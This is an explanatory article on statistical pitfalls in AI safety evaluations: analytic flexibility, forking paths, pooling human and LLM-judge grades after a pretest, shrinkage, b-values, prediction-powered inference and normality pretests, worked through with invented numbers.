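# Analytic flexibility and pretesting in the analysis of AI safety evaluations

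## How choices made after seeing the data change error rates

Analytic flexibility, the freedom to choose among several defensible ways of analysing the same data, exists in any field that draws conclusions from samples. Developers, governments and outside researchers run AI safety evaluations to find out whether an AI system does harmful things or helps people do them. Analytic flexibility matters here because these evaluations usually end in a statistical claim, such as that a model fails on fewer than 8% of harmful prompts or gives novices no significant help with a dangerous task. Such claims carry an error rate, conventionally 5%, which is correct only if the analyst chose the analysis before seeing the data.

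### One model and 1,000 harmful prompts

Suppose a developer sends a language model 1,000 harmful prompts, and a grader marks each answer as a refusal or a failure. The model fails on 62 of them. The developer wants to tell a regulator that the failure rate is below 8%.

The estimand is the exact quantity the analyst wants to estimate. There are at least two candidates: the failure rate on these 1,000 prompts, which the developer already knows is 6.2%, and the rate over all the harmful requests from which the prompts were sampled. According to IET's *Why AI benchmarks don't prove real world reliability*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of test items from accuracy across a broader population of similar tasks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adds that a harm rate depends on the model,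 how the tester elicits the answers, and the scoring rule, so a stricter grader gets a higher rate from an unchanged model. Here the estimand will be the failure rate over the wider population, under one grading rule, with the 1,000 prompts treated as a random sample.

A confidence interval is a range computed from the sample that allows for random variation in sampling. For 62 failures in 1,000, the usual 95% formula gives 0.062 ± 1.96 × √(0.062 × 0.938 / 1,000), or 4.7% to 7.7%. Coverage is the share of such intervals that contain the true value over repeated studies. If the developer repeated the study many times with fresh prompts, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate.

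Analysts can also test the claim "below 8%". In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi assume that the true rate is at or above the threshold and reject that assumption only if the data would be very surprising under it. The p-value measures this surprise as the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the assumption were true. Analysts conventionally call a result "significant" when its p-value is below 0.05. With 1,000 prompts and a threshold of 8%, the model passes if it fails 65 times or fewer. A model with a true rate of exactly 8% averages 80 failures and has 65 or fewer in about 4.3% of samples.

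That 4.3% is the test's type I error rate, which is how often it reports an effect when there is none. Here, the effect is a failure rate below 8%. Power is how often the test detects an effect that does exist. A model that truly fails 5% of the time passes in about 98% of samples, compared with about 77% for a model that fails 6% of the time and 29% for one that fails 7% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones had too little power at the thresholds implied by their policy claims.

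*Is N-Hacking Ever OK?* distinguishes the type I error rate from the probability that a positive result is false. Suppose developers submit 100 models, of which 80 have a true failure rate of 8% and 20 have a true failure rate of 6%. On average, about 3.4 of the first group and 15.4 of the second pass, so 18% of the passes are wrong, even though the test's type I error rate is still 4.3%.

### False reassurance and false alarm

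False reassurance is concluding that a system is safe enough when it is not, and a false alarm is concluding that a system is unsafe when it is safe enough. The developer's test starts from the assumption that the model is unsafe, so its type I error is false reassurance. Many evaluations start from the opposite assumption. An uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system, normally starts from the assumption that the AI makes no difference. Its type I error is therefore a false alarm, and low power makes false reassurance more likely.

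Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that uplift studies should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because overlooking a model that pushes a malicious user past a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false alarm. They ask for at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern. They also want lenient corrections for multiple testing, because strict ones can hide real risks.

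Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false positives but makes a test more likely to miss a real deterioration. Suppose the old version of a model truly fails on 6% of harmful prompts and the new version on 9%, and each is tested on a separate set of 1,000 prompts. A standard two-sided test at the 5% level misses the deterioration about 28% of the time. If the developer makes ten such comparisons, one per language, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. The false-alarm rate for each language falls to 0.5%, and the chance of missing a real deterioration rises to about 60%.

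False reassurance is even harder to avoid when harms are rare. Kaur calculates that if a model's true harm rate is 1%, an evaluation needs 299 prompts without a single failure to keep the risk of false certification under 5%. By the same arithmetic, a rate of one in 1,000 requires 2,995 prompts, and a model with that rate would produce no failures on the developer's 1,000 prompts 37% of the time.

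### Why the 5% needs a fixed analysis

An error rate is how often a decision rule would reach the wrong conclusion across all the samples that could have been drawn. The 4.3% applies to the rule "Count the failures on all 1,000 prompts and pass the model at 65 or fewer." If the analyst instead reads the answers and then decides which ones to count, the error rate is unknown until someone specifies what the analyst would have done with every other sample that could have been drawn.

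Repeated attempts are the simplest case. Suppose a model sits exactly at the threshold, the test has a 5% error rate, and the developer draws a fresh set of prompts up to *k* times and reports whichever set the model passes. Each attempt gives the right answer with probability 0.95, so the probability that at least one gives false reassurance is 1 − 0.95^*k*. This is nearly 10% for two attempts, 23% for five and 40% for ten, and it first exceeds 50% at fourteen.

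Analysts usually reanalyze the same answers instead of drawing new ones, so their attempts are correlated. If two grading rules agree on 990 of the 1,000 answers, the model will nearly always pass under both or fail under both, and the second attempt adds little to the chance of a false positive. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, simulated testing several outcomes and reporting one that was statistically significant. With ten uncorrelated outcomes, roughly 40% of runs produced a false positive, as the formula predicts. The rate fell as the correlation rose, but larger samples did not reduce it.

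### The simulation of Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn

The best-known demonstration comes from psychology. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) generated 15,000 samples of pure noise, with 20 observations in each group, and simulated four analytic choices that psychologists at the time thought acceptable. They counted how often at least one of the available analyses was significant at the 5% level. The right-hand column below gives a rough counterpart for the test of the model.

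| Choice left open | False positives | Counterpart in a model evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Two correlated outcomes, or their average | 9.5% | A strict grader, a lenient one, or the mean of both |
| Ten more observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% | More prompts after an unwelcome result |
| Adjusting for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% | Adjusting for prompt type |
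| Dropping one of three conditions, or keeping all | 12.6% | Leaving out one of three system prompts |
| The first two together | 14.4% | |
| The first three together | 30.9% | |
| All four together | 60.7% | |

The three tests in the first row would give a false-positive rate of 14.3% if they were independent, but the rate is lower because they are correlated. In the last row, where all four choices are open, a researcher is more likely than not to get a significant result even when there is no real effect. Tightening the significance level to 1% still leaves a false-positive rate of 21.5%. These figures assume that the researcher tries every option until a result is significant, so they measure the false-positive rate that the rules allowed, not the share of published findings that are false.

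Simmons and colleagues also ran real experiments. In one, students who listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than students who listened to another song, with a p-value of 0.040. The first write-up mentioned 20 participants and an adjustment for father's age. The full account gave 34 participants, a third song that had been dropped, checks for significance after every ten or so people, and many other measurements. Without the adjustment for father's age, the p-value was 0.33. In *False-Positive Citations* (2018), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn recalled that everyone had known such practices were wrong but had thought them wrong in the way jaywalking is, while their simulations showed that the practices were closer to bank robbery.

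*Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* points out that hunting for significance also raises power when the effect is real, for example from 20% to 40%. In a search for harm, that might look attractive, since it means fewer missed dangers, though more false alarms. But a developer who hopes to find no harm has a reason to hunt for non-significance instead. In the earlier example of a new model version that truly fails more often, one test misses the deterioration 28% of the time. Given five independent analyses and the freedom to report any that comes out non-significant, the developer can miss it with probability 1 − 0.72^5, or 81%, while false alarms become very rare. Correlation between the analyses would reduce the 81%, as before, but this kind of hunting would still increase misses and reduce false alarms.

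### Forking paths

The error rate can rise even when the analyst runs a single test instead of trying several and picking one. Gelman and Loken (2013) showed in *The garden of forking paths* that this can happen if different data would have led the analyst to choose a different test.

Gelman and Loken give the example of a study which reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. The researchers combined the two colours. Gelman and Loken argue that if only pink had shown a difference, a paper about pink would have fitted the theory just as well. The study counted days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile, while another study in the same journal that year compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the rest. Each choice had a precedent in the literature and may not have felt like a choice to the researchers.

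The same problem can affect the test of the model. Suppose 500 of the prompts are in English and 500 are translations, the true failure rate is exactly 8% in both halves, and the analyst reads the answers before testing. In some samples, the translated prompts produce many failures and a few of them look garbled, so the analyst leaves out the translations. In others, the English prompts produce many failures and some of them are near-duplicates, so the analyst keeps only the translations. Otherwise, the analyst uses all 1,000 prompts. The analyst runs only one test per sample and has a decent reason for each choice. But if the analyst ends up with a passing set whenever at least one of the three would pass, the model passes in about 11% of samples instead of 5%.

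Researchers often reply that they ran only one analysis on the data they had. Gelman and Loken accept this but argue that it doesn't make the p-value valid, because a p-value by definition depends on data that did not occur. It is therefore fair to ask anyone who reports one what analysis they would have run if the data had been different. Gelman and Loken also say the problem is small when effects and samples are large and there is little measurement error. In a safety evaluation, forking paths cause errors mainly when the true failure rate is near the threshold. A model that truly fails on 2% of prompts will pass the 8% test under any sensible analysis.

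### Where the choices arise in model evaluation

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) sorts the open choices in machine learning experiments by stage: selecting the model, writing the prompt, setting the sampling parameters, designing the experiment, processing the responses, analysing them and reporting. Many of these choices are easy to vary and have no principled default. Combining twelve prompt wordings, three model families, four temperature settings (temperature controls how random the output is) and two rules for retrying after a refusal gives 288 versions of one experiment, before anyone has picked a metric. Trying another version is also often easier than in psychology, where it may require new participants, because an evaluator can often just run the script again.

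Choices at a single stage, such as prompt wording, can have a large effect on results. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) compared the published benchmark scores of embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, with the scores the same models get across many plausible prompts. Most published scores were above the median across prompts. The paper calls this "prompt hacking", but it need not be deliberate, because a developer may simply report the prompt that worked best during development.

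*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines whether larger models register more strongly, in their internal activity, that they are under evaluation. In every model family in the study, the correlation with model size was positive under some prompt wordings and negative under others. Two earlier publications had disagreed about the sign, and both of their results fall within the range that this one design produced. More test items would not have resolved the disagreement, because different prompts rank the models differently, but averaging over prompts can.

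### Fixed choices, pretests and choices guided by the result

Preregistration means publicly recording the hypotheses and analysis plan before anyone collects or sees the data. Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020) add in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* that researchers must then report every analysis they planned, and that plans should be specific enough to allow only one reading.

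A multiverse analysis runs every defensible version of an analysis and reports all the results, sometimes as a specification curve, which plots the effect estimates in order of size. Steegen et al. (2016) coined the term and applied the method to the study that had used days 7–14. That study had reported an effect on religiosity with a p-value of 0.012, but the effect was significant in only 7 of 120 versions.

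Both remedies address choices guided by the result, where the analyst sees the main finding and lets it influence which version to report. A pretest, by contrast, is a preliminary test on the data whose result decides how the main analysis is done. Rubin (2017), writing on *The garden of forking paths*, gives the example of a researcher who drops a question from a questionnaire if it lowers the consistency of the answers in that particular sample. The researcher could write this rule down in advance and apply it without seeing the main result, but the analysis would still depend on the sample, because a different sample could have led the researcher to keep the question.

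An evaluator might decide to pool human and automated grades if a test finds no significant disagreement between them, and otherwise to use only the human grades. Statisticians call this kind of two-step rule a pretest estimator. Because the rule is explicit, they can calculate its error rate, which they can't do for an analyst's unrecorded judgement. That rate may differ from the final test's nominal 5%, because the usual formula for the final test doesn't account for the step that selected it.

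## Pooling human and automated grades after testing whether they agree

Human graders are slow and expensive, so evaluators often leave most of the grading to an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs. This gives them a few grades they trust and many they trust less. Pooling the two sets after a pretest of whether they agree is a natural compromise. The example below uses invented numbers, so the true failure rate is known.

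### A judge that misses failures

Suppose a model gives unsafe outputs 10% of the time. Human graders, who make no systematic errors, grade a random sample of 200 outputs. Their estimate, Y₀, has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of σ₀ = √(0.10 × 0.90 / 200), or 2.12 percentage points. An LLM judge grades 5,000 other outputs from the same population but misses some unsafe ones, so its estimate, Y₁, averages 6%. The judge's standard error is σ₁ = √(0.06 × 0.94 / 5,000), or 0.34 points, and its bias, Δ, is −4 points. The evaluator doesn't know the true rate or the bias.

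In *Introducing the b-value*, Lin, Bickel and Ding (2026) analyse the same set-up, where one estimate is unbiased but imprecise and another is precise but may be biased. Their examples include a small randomised trial alongside a large observational dataset.

The evaluator first computes the difference D = Y₁ − Y₀, which has a standard error of s = √(σ₀² + σ₁²), or 2.15 points. If D is within 1.96 standard errors of zero (4.2 points here), the difference is not significant at the 5% level, so the pretest passes and the evaluator pools the two estimates. Otherwise, the evaluator uses the human grades alone.

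Pooling by inverse variance gives each estimate a weight proportional to one over its squared standard error. The judge's weight is w = σ₀²/s² = 0.976, which leaves the humans with 2.4%. The whole procedure fits in one line:

T = Y₀ + w · D · 1{|D| ≤ 1.96s}

The last factor equals 1 when the pretest passes, so T is the pooled estimate, (1 − w)Y₀ + wY₁. When the pretest fails, the factor is 0 and T is Y₀.

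### The bias of the pretest estimator

Y₀ is unbiased, so any bias in T comes from the second term. Let X = D/s, which is normal with mean δ = Δ/s and standard deviation 1, and let c = 1.96. The probability of passing is P = Φ(c − δ) − Φ(−c − δ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The bias is w · s times the average of X, counting X as zero whenever the pretest fails. To find that average, split X into δ and the random part X − δ. The first part contributes δP. The second contributes the integral of zφ(z) from −c − δ to c − δ, where φ is the normal density. Since zφ(z) is the derivative of −φ(z), the integral is φ(c + δ) − φ(c − δ). Adding the two parts gives

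bias = w · s · [δP − φ(c − δ) + φ(c + δ)]

In this case δ is −1.86 and P is 0.539. The two densities are 0.0003 and 0.397, so the bracketed term is −0.607. Multiplying it by w · s (2.10 points) gives a bias of −1.27 points, and T averages 8.7%.

That average combines two very different outcomes. When the pretest passes, T centres on 6.1%, which is too low. When it fails, T averages 11.8%, which is too high because the pretest fails mostly when the human sample happens to contain too many failures. The first term of the formula alone would give a bias of about −2.1 points, and these overestimates offset part of it.

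### Coverage and false reassurance

The pretest passes about 54% of the time. When it does, the pooled estimate centres on 10 − 0.976 × 4 = 6.1%, with a standard error of 0.33 points, so a typical 95% interval runs from 5.4% to 6.7%. The true rate of 10% is almost twelve standard errors from the centre, so these intervals essentially never contain it.

In the other 46% of evaluations, the interval is Y₀ ± 4.2 points, and it contains the true rate 94.6% of the time. The 0% and 94.6% coverage rates are conditional, because each describes only the datasets that passed the test or only those that failed it. The unconditional rate, over all datasets, is 0.539 × 0 + 0.461 × 0.946, or about 44%, but the evaluator would report 95%.

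Suppose the true failure rate is 10% and the developer must show that it is below 8%. The evaluator uses a one-sided 5% test, certifying the model if the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors is below 8%. With human grades alone, the estimate has to be below 4.5%, which happens in about 0.5% of evaluations. A pooled estimate only has to be below about 7.5%, and nearly all pooled estimates are. The evaluator therefore wrongly certifies the model in about 54% of evaluations, which is nearly every evaluation where the pretest passes.

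These calculations hold the standard errors at their true values. A real evaluator would have to estimate them, which would change the figures slightly.

The pretest fails to protect the evaluator because its null hypothesis is that the judge is unbiased, and 200 human grades give it only a 46% chance of detecting a 4-point bias. Passing is weak evidence of agreement, yet the evaluator then treats the bias as exactly zero. Inverse-variance weighting makes this worse because it gives the judge's estimate more weight when its variance is low, regardless of its bias.

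Using a stricter 1% significance level for the pretest raises false reassurance to 76%, because the evaluator needs stronger evidence to reject the judge and the pretest therefore passes more often. At the 25% level, false reassurance falls to 24%, still far above 0.5%.

### Why moderate bias does the most harm

In the next table, the judge's average varies while the true rate stays at 10%. Root-mean-square error combines bias and random variation into a single measure of typical error size.

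| Judge's average | Pretest passes | Coverage | Root-mean-square error | False reassurance at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no bias) | 95% | 91% | 1.2 points | 0.5% |
| 9% | 93% | 34% | 1.6 points | 0.5% |
| 8% | 85% | 13% | 2.3 points | 3% |
| 7% | 71% | 26% | 2.9 points | 59% |
| 6% | 54% | 44% | 3.2 points | 54% |
| 4% | 20% | 78% | 3.1 points | 20% |
| 2% | 4% | 94% | 2.4 points | 4% |
| Human grades alone | n/a | 95% | 2.1 points | 0.5% |

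A judge that averages 2% is so far off that it nearly always fails the pretest. A judge that averages 9% usually passes, but it makes the pooled estimate only about a point too low, which is too small an error to get the model certified. False reassurance peaks at about 64%, when the judge's bias is about −3.3 points. That bias is large enough to move the pooled estimate below the limit but small enough to pass the pretest about two times in three. Coverage is lowest at a smaller bias, around −2 points, because the pooled interval is so narrow that even a small shift moves it off the true value.

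Coverage is only 91% even when the judge is unbiased. The pretest still fails 5% of the time, when the two samples happen to differ a lot, usually because the human sample is unrepresentative. The evaluator then discards the judge's grades and keeps only the human sample. In those datasets, the interval contains the true rate only about 18% of the time.

A judge that flags too many outputs would cause the opposite error. If it overstated a safe model's failure rate by a few points, its grades would often pass the pretest, and the pooled estimate would make the model look unsafe.

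### From Bancroft to Leeb and Pötscher

Statisticians have long known about this problem. Paindaveine, Rasoafaraniaina and Verdebout's *Preliminary Test Estimation in ULAN Models* (2019) traces pretest estimation to Bancroft's *On Biases in Estimation Due to the Use of Preliminary Tests* (1944). Paull then studied how Bancroft's pooling procedure changes the error rate and power of the test that follows it, according to Saxena and Srivastava's *Inference for a Linear Hypothesis Model Using Two Preliminary Tests of Significance* (1970).

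Paull (1950), in *On a Preliminary Test for Pooling Mean Squares*, studied the analysis of variance, where researchers often have two estimates of random variation and can pool them if a pretest suggests they are equal. He found that pretests at the 5% or 25% level often disturbed the final test enough to cause incorrect inferences. He recommended pooling only when the ratio of the two estimates was less than twice the median it would have if the underlying variances were equal.

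*Estimation of variance after a preliminary test of homogeneity* (1975) calculated the best cut-off for pooling two variance estimates. With average relative risk as the criterion and a one-sided alternative, it was a ratio of 1. For two samples of equal size, that corresponds to a pretest at the 50% level, so the researcher would decline to pool half the time even when the two variances were equal. These results concern variances, but raising the pretest level also helps in the constructed case, where a pretest at the 50% level would reduce false reassurance from 54% to about 12%.

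A common defence of pretesting is that the problem disappears in large samples. Paindaveine and colleagues prove a theorem that supports this. If the bias is fixed and nonzero, and the pretest becomes certain to detect it as the sample grows, the pretest estimator becomes equivalent to the unbiased one. In the constructed case, if humans graded 1,000 outputs instead of 200, a judge with a 4-point bias would pass the pretest only about 2% of the time.

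However, a larger sample also makes smaller biases harmful. With the same 1,000 human grades, a judge with a 2-point bias would pass the pretest about half the time, and coverage would be about 47%. At every sample size, some biases are small enough for the pretest to miss often but still large compared with the width of the pooled interval.

This pretest is a simple example of choosing a statistical model from the data, because the evaluator chooses between a model in which the judge has no bias and one in which it may have some. Leeb and Pötscher (2005) discuss such choices in general in *Model Selection and Inference*. They call it a myth that a selection method that picks the right model in large samples has no effect on later inference. They also discuss an impossibility result about estimating the distribution of an estimator after model selection.

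The constructed case shows why the evaluator can't calculate the true coverage and correct for it. Coverage depends on δ, the judge's bias measured in standard errors of D. The only estimate of δ is D/s, which has a standard error of 1 however many outputs the evaluator collects. An evaluator who observes a difference of one standard error can't tell whether δ is 0, which gives 91% coverage, or −2, which gives less than 50%.

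Adjusting the level of the pretest doesn't solve the problem either. Wang and Lin (2026), in *Divide-and-shrink*, call a method safe if adding outside data never increases its expected squared error above that of the unbiased estimate alone. They prove, in an example with normally distributed estimates, that the pretest estimator is unsafe at every test level, because some size of bias always makes it worse than the unbiased estimate. In the table, that happens once the judge's bias approaches 2 points, where the pretest estimator's typical error exceeds the 2.1 for human grades alone.

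### The case for pooling

Pooling makes estimates much more precise when the judge is unbiased. The half-width of the interval falls from 4.2 points to 0.8 when the pretest passes, and the typical error over all datasets falls from 2.1 points to 1.2. The benefit is clearest for a model that is safe enough. If the true rate is 6% and the judge is unbiased, the model is certified as below 8% in about 32% of evaluations using 200 human grades alone, and in about 97% using the pretest procedure.

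Yunus and Khan (2007), in *Increasing power of the test through pre-test*, make a similar case in regression. They compare three ways to test the intercept of a line when they suspect the value of its slope: assume that value, leave the slope free, or let a pretest decide between the two. They conclude that the pretest version balances error rate and power reasonably well in large samples.

This argument depends on suspecting beforehand that the judge is biased. An evaluator with good evidence that the judge is nearly unbiased on this kind of output may do well to pool. The pretest adds little to that evidence, because it passes 85% of the time for a judge with a 2-point bias and 95% of the time for a judge with none. Declining to pool an accurate judge's grades reduces precision, which more human grading can restore, but pooling a lenient judge's grades can lead the evaluator to certify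 an unsafe model based on a narrow interval that doesn't reflect the judge's bias.

### Shrinkage instead of a yes-or-no decision

The pretest estimator switches abruptly between pooling the two sets of grades and using only the human ones. When the human and automated grades differ by 4.2 points, the judge gets 97.6% of the weight, but just beyond that difference it gets none. Shrinkage methods change the estimate gradually as the difference grows.

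Wang and Lin's method splits the unbiased estimate into two independent parts, the pooled estimate and an estimate of how far the outside data shift it. It then shrinks each part towards zero by an amount that depends on the data. They prove that, under normality, the method's expected squared error is never larger than that of the unbiased estimate, however different the two sources are.

For a single failure rate, though, their formula returns the human estimate unchanged. It can improve on the human estimates only when the evaluator estimates at least three quantities together, such as failure rates for several kinds of harm. Even then, the guaranteed improvement is in the combined error, so the estimate for one kind of harm could get worse. Shrinking towards zero also lowers the estimated failure rates, which makes the system look safer, although the effect is slight when the standard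 errors are small compared with the rates.

Lin and colleagues prefer soft-thresholding, which works for a single rate, partly because they find that its worst-case error is lower than the pretest estimator's. It pools the human and automated grades as the pretest estimator does when the difference between them is small. When the difference is large, it still moves the human estimate towards the judge's, but by no more than a fixed amount (4.1 points in the constructed case). The estimate therefore doesn't jump when the difference crosses the cut-off.

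That ranking depends on how the analyst sets the cut-offs. When both are 1.96, soft-thresholding has a typical error of 0.5 points for an unbiased judge, compared with 1.2 for the pretest estimator. For a judge with a 2-point bias, its error is 1.9 points, compared with 2.3. At a 4-point bias it is slightly worse, at 3.4 points compared with 3.2. For a very large bias its error approaches 4.6 points, because it still moves the estimate towards the grades of a judge that the pretest estimator would have dropped. Soft-thresholding at this cut-off is a better choice for an evaluator who expects small biases, and it limits the error from large ones, but the evaluator still needs to know how biased the judge might be.

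### Reporting how much bias a claim can survive

Lin and colleagues' main proposal is to make that need explicit. The analyst reports a series of intervals instead of one, and each is valid if the judge's bias is no larger than a stated bound. They measure the bound, *b*, in standard errors of the unbiased estimate. The b-value is the bound at which a significant result stops being significant.

Suppose that in one evaluation the humans flag 17 of their 200 outputs, or 8.5%, and the judge flags 6%. The 2.5-point difference passes the pretest, and the pooled estimate is 6.1%. An ordinary analysis would certify the model as below 8%. But if the judge might be too lenient, the evaluator has to add the largest plausible understatement to the upper limit. For the simple pooled estimate, the claim holds only if the judge understates the failure rate by less than about 1.4 points, which gives a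 b-value of about 0.67. A reader who knows that LLM judges have understated failure rates by more than that in similar work can reject the claim even though the pretest passed.

Comparing the intervals also shows when pooling doesn't help. If the evaluator allows for a bias of up to 4 points in either direction, a valid interval around the pooled estimate has a half-width of 4.4 points. The human grades alone give a half-width of 4.2 points with no assumption about the judge. In this case, pooling by inverse variance narrows the interval only if the evaluator can justify a bias bound below about 3.7 points.

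The b-value's weakness is that it has no built-in standard for how much bias is plausible. Evidence about plausible bias has to come from elsewhere, such as earlier comparisons of the same judge with human graders. A developer who wants to certify a model could still argue for a generous reading of a small b-value, but would at least be making that argument openly.

### Splitting the sample

Using separate data for the pretest and the final estimate is a standard way to keep a choice based on the pretest from distorting the estimate. In the constructed case, the evaluator could run the pretest on half of each set of grades, 100 from humans and 2,500 from the judge, and use the other halves for the final estimate.

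Splitting the human grades solves one problem. After a failed pretest, the remaining 100 human grades are a fresh random sample, so their 95% interval has its full coverage. This would also be true if the automated judge were unbiased. Without splitting, an unbiased judge would tend to fail the pretest when the human sample was most unrepresentative, and the estimate would then rely on that sample alone.

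But when the pretest passes, the evaluator still pools the human grades with the judge's, and the fresh half of the judge's grades has the same bias as the first. The smaller pretest also has less power, so it passes about 74% of the time instead of 54%. Overall coverage falls from 44% to about 25%, and false reassurance rises to about 74%. Splitting the sample helps when the analyst uses the data to choose among analyses that would each be valid if chosen in advance, but pooling with this judge would be invalid even if chosen in advance.

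Čiginas, Burakauskaitė and Kim (2026), in *Toward design-based inference for data integration*, use a pretest in a setting where a wrong decision does much less harm. They combine a large non-random source, such as volunteers or administrative records, with a random sample drawn only from the people the source left out. They use the pretest to choose between fitting one regression to both sets of data and fitting the random sample separately. Both versions converge on the true population total as the random sample grows, however the non-random source arose. A wrong decision therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not make it converge on the wrong total.

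### Correcting the judge with human labels

Evaluators can get similar protection from prediction-powered inference, in which the judge grades both the 5,000 outputs and the 200 that humans graded. The evaluator takes the judge's failure rate on the 5,000 and adds a correction equal to the failure rate humans found on the 200 minus the rate the judge found on the same 200. If the judge understates the failure rate by 4 percentage points on both sets, the correction adds those 4 points back on average. The evaluator doesn't have to decide whether the judge is unbiased, so there is no pretest.

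The precision this adds depends on how often the humans and the judge disagree about individual outputs. Suppose the judge flags 60% of the unsafe outputs and none of the safe ones. It then disagrees with the humans on 4% of outputs, and the standard error of the corrected estimate is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 200 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 5,000), or 1.43 points. The 95% half-width is 2.8 points, compared with 4.2 for the human grades alone. To match that without the judge, the evaluator would need about 440 human grades instead of 200.

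The estimate centres on 10%, and the chance of false reassurance at the 8% limit falls to about 0.1%. The method also helps the evaluator certify a model that is safe enough. If the true failure rate is 6% and the judge again catches 60% of failures, the evaluator certifies the model about 56% of the time, compared with 32% using human grades alone. Pooling with an unbiased judge achieves 97%, but this method doesn't require the judge to be unbiased.

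A judge with the same 6% average can be much less useful. If it catches only 40% of the unsafe outputs and wrongly flags about 2% of the safe ones, it disagrees with the humans on 8% of outputs. The standard error is then 2.0 points, hardly better than the 2.1 from human grades alone. Multiplying the judge's contribution by a weight below 1, chosen to minimise the variance, lowers the standard error to about 1.9 points.

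The weighted version has the same form as what Wang and Lin call the calibration estimator, which adjusts an estimate using a second quantity measured in two datasets. They show that it can be badly biased when the datasets differ. Here the second quantity is the judge's failure rate, measured on the human-graded outputs and on the rest. The correction works if the judge behaves the same way on both, which the evaluator can arrange by choosing at random which outputs humans grade. If humans instead grade the most worrying-looking outputs, or the 5,000 come from a later version of the model, the correction may be wrong, and a larger judge sample won't fix it.

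The human grades also have to be right. The correction moves the estimate towards the humans' standard, so the corrected estimate will miss any failures that they systematically miss. With a 4% disagreement rate, the evaluator should expect only about eight disagreements among 200 outputs. The usual normal interval is only approximate with so few, and an evaluator who wants to certify a model close to the limit would need more human grades.

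## Checking normality and parallel trends before the main test

Textbooks often tell researchers to check the assumptions of a statistical test before running it. Statisticians have studied two of these checks closely. They found that checking whether data follow a normal distribution does little damage to the overall error rate, but checking whether two groups were already on the same trend can make a biased estimate worse.

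### Choosing a test by checking for normality

The t test compares the averages of two groups. Its false positive rate is exact if the data in both groups are normally distributed with equal variances. The Mann-Whitney test compares ranks instead and doesn't need normality. Researchers often choose between them with the Shapiro-Wilk test, whose null hypothesis is that the data are normal. They run the Mann-Whitney test if Shapiro-Wilk rejects normality and the t test otherwise.

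Rochon, Gondan and Kieser (2012), in *To test or not to test*, simulated this routine with 10 to 50 observations per group. Both groups always came from the same distribution, so every significant difference was a false positive. In one version, each group had to pass the Shapiro-Wilk test separately. For each setting, they drew pairs of samples until 10,000 pairs had passed, then counted how often the t test was significant at the 5% level.

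The problem was worst for exponential data, which have many small values and a long tail of large ones. With 30 observations per group and a normality pretest at the 10% level, the t test gave false positives in 17.0% of the pairs of samples that passed, compared with 4.7% when there was no pretest. The rate among pairs that passed rose with sample size, from 9.1% with 10 observations per group to 21.0% with 50.

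In another version, Rochon and colleagues ran one Shapiro-Wilk test on the combined residuals (each value minus its group's average) from both groups. With 50 values per group and a pretest level of 0.5%, the t test's false-positive rate among the samples that passed was 79.2%.

Exponential samples that pass a normality test produce too many false positives because they don't represent the population. A sample passes mainly when it lacks the long tail, and such a sample has too little spread. The t test uses that spread to estimate how much the group averages would vary by chance. But the average of an exponential sample is statistically independent of the sample's shape, so when each group passes separately, the averages vary as much as they would without the pretest. The t test therefore divides differences of the usual size by standard errors that are too small. A false-positive rate of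 17% implies that they are about a third too small.

Pretesting can also raise the false positive rate of the Mann-Whitney test. With uniform data (all values in a range are equally likely), 10 observations per group and a pretest level of 0.5%, the test gave false positives in 23.3% of the pairs of samples that failed the pretest. Rochon and colleagues explain that such a weak pretest rejects only extreme samples, and usually only one sample in a pair is extreme. The Mann-Whitney test then finds a difference between the extreme sample and the ordinary one.

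### Why the overall error rate stays near 5%

Rochon and colleagues also ran the whole routine 100,000 times per setting without discarding any samples, and the overall false-positive rate was between 4.7% and 5.6% in every setting. As with coverage in the pooling example, this rate is an average of the two conditional rates, weighted by how often the pretest passes and fails.

The false positive rate among datasets that pass the normality pretest can be very high only if few datasets pass. At 50 observations per group, the t test with no pretest gives false positives in 5.1% of exponential datasets. Datasets that both pass the pretest and give a false positive therefore make up at most 5.1% of the total. If they are also 79.2% of the datasets that pass, then at most 6.4% of all datasets can pass. The real share is far lower, because the Shapiro-Wilk test rejects normality for exponential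 data almost every time at that sample size.

The same reasoning limits the whole routine's error rate. Each of its false positives is a false positive of either the t test or the Mann-Whitney test, and each test alone has an error rate of about 5%, so the routine's rate can't exceed about 10%. Pooling human and automated grades had no such limit, because an interval computed from human grades pooled with a lenient judge's grades nearly always misses the true failure rate, with or without a pretest.

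The routine can still reduce power. When Rochon and colleagues simulated a real difference between two groups of 30 drawn from exponential distributions, the t test alone detected it 72% of the time, compared with 61% for the routine with a normality pretest at the 10% level. Nearly all the datasets failed the pretest, so the routine used the Mann-Whitney test, which was less powerful here.

### Which error rate matters to a reader

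Rochon and colleagues argue that the overall rate is the relevant one. The rate among samples that pass the normality test would apply to researchers who kept drawing new samples until one looked normal, which is not what researchers do.

But someone reading a single report knows that the data passed the normality pretest, so the relevant error rate is the one among passes. The reader usually doesn't know what distribution the data came from, though, and that brings the rate back down. Suppose half of all studies have normal data and half have exponential data, with 30 observations per group, and each group is pretested at the 10% level. About 81% of the normal datasets pass. If 1% of the exponential ones pass, they make up only 1.2% of all passes, and the t test's error rate among all passes is about 5.1%.

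Outside knowledge can change this. Task completion times, for example, are usually skewed, with a few people taking very long. If a sample of 30 completion times per group passes a normality test, it probably passed by luck, and 17% is a better guide than 5%.

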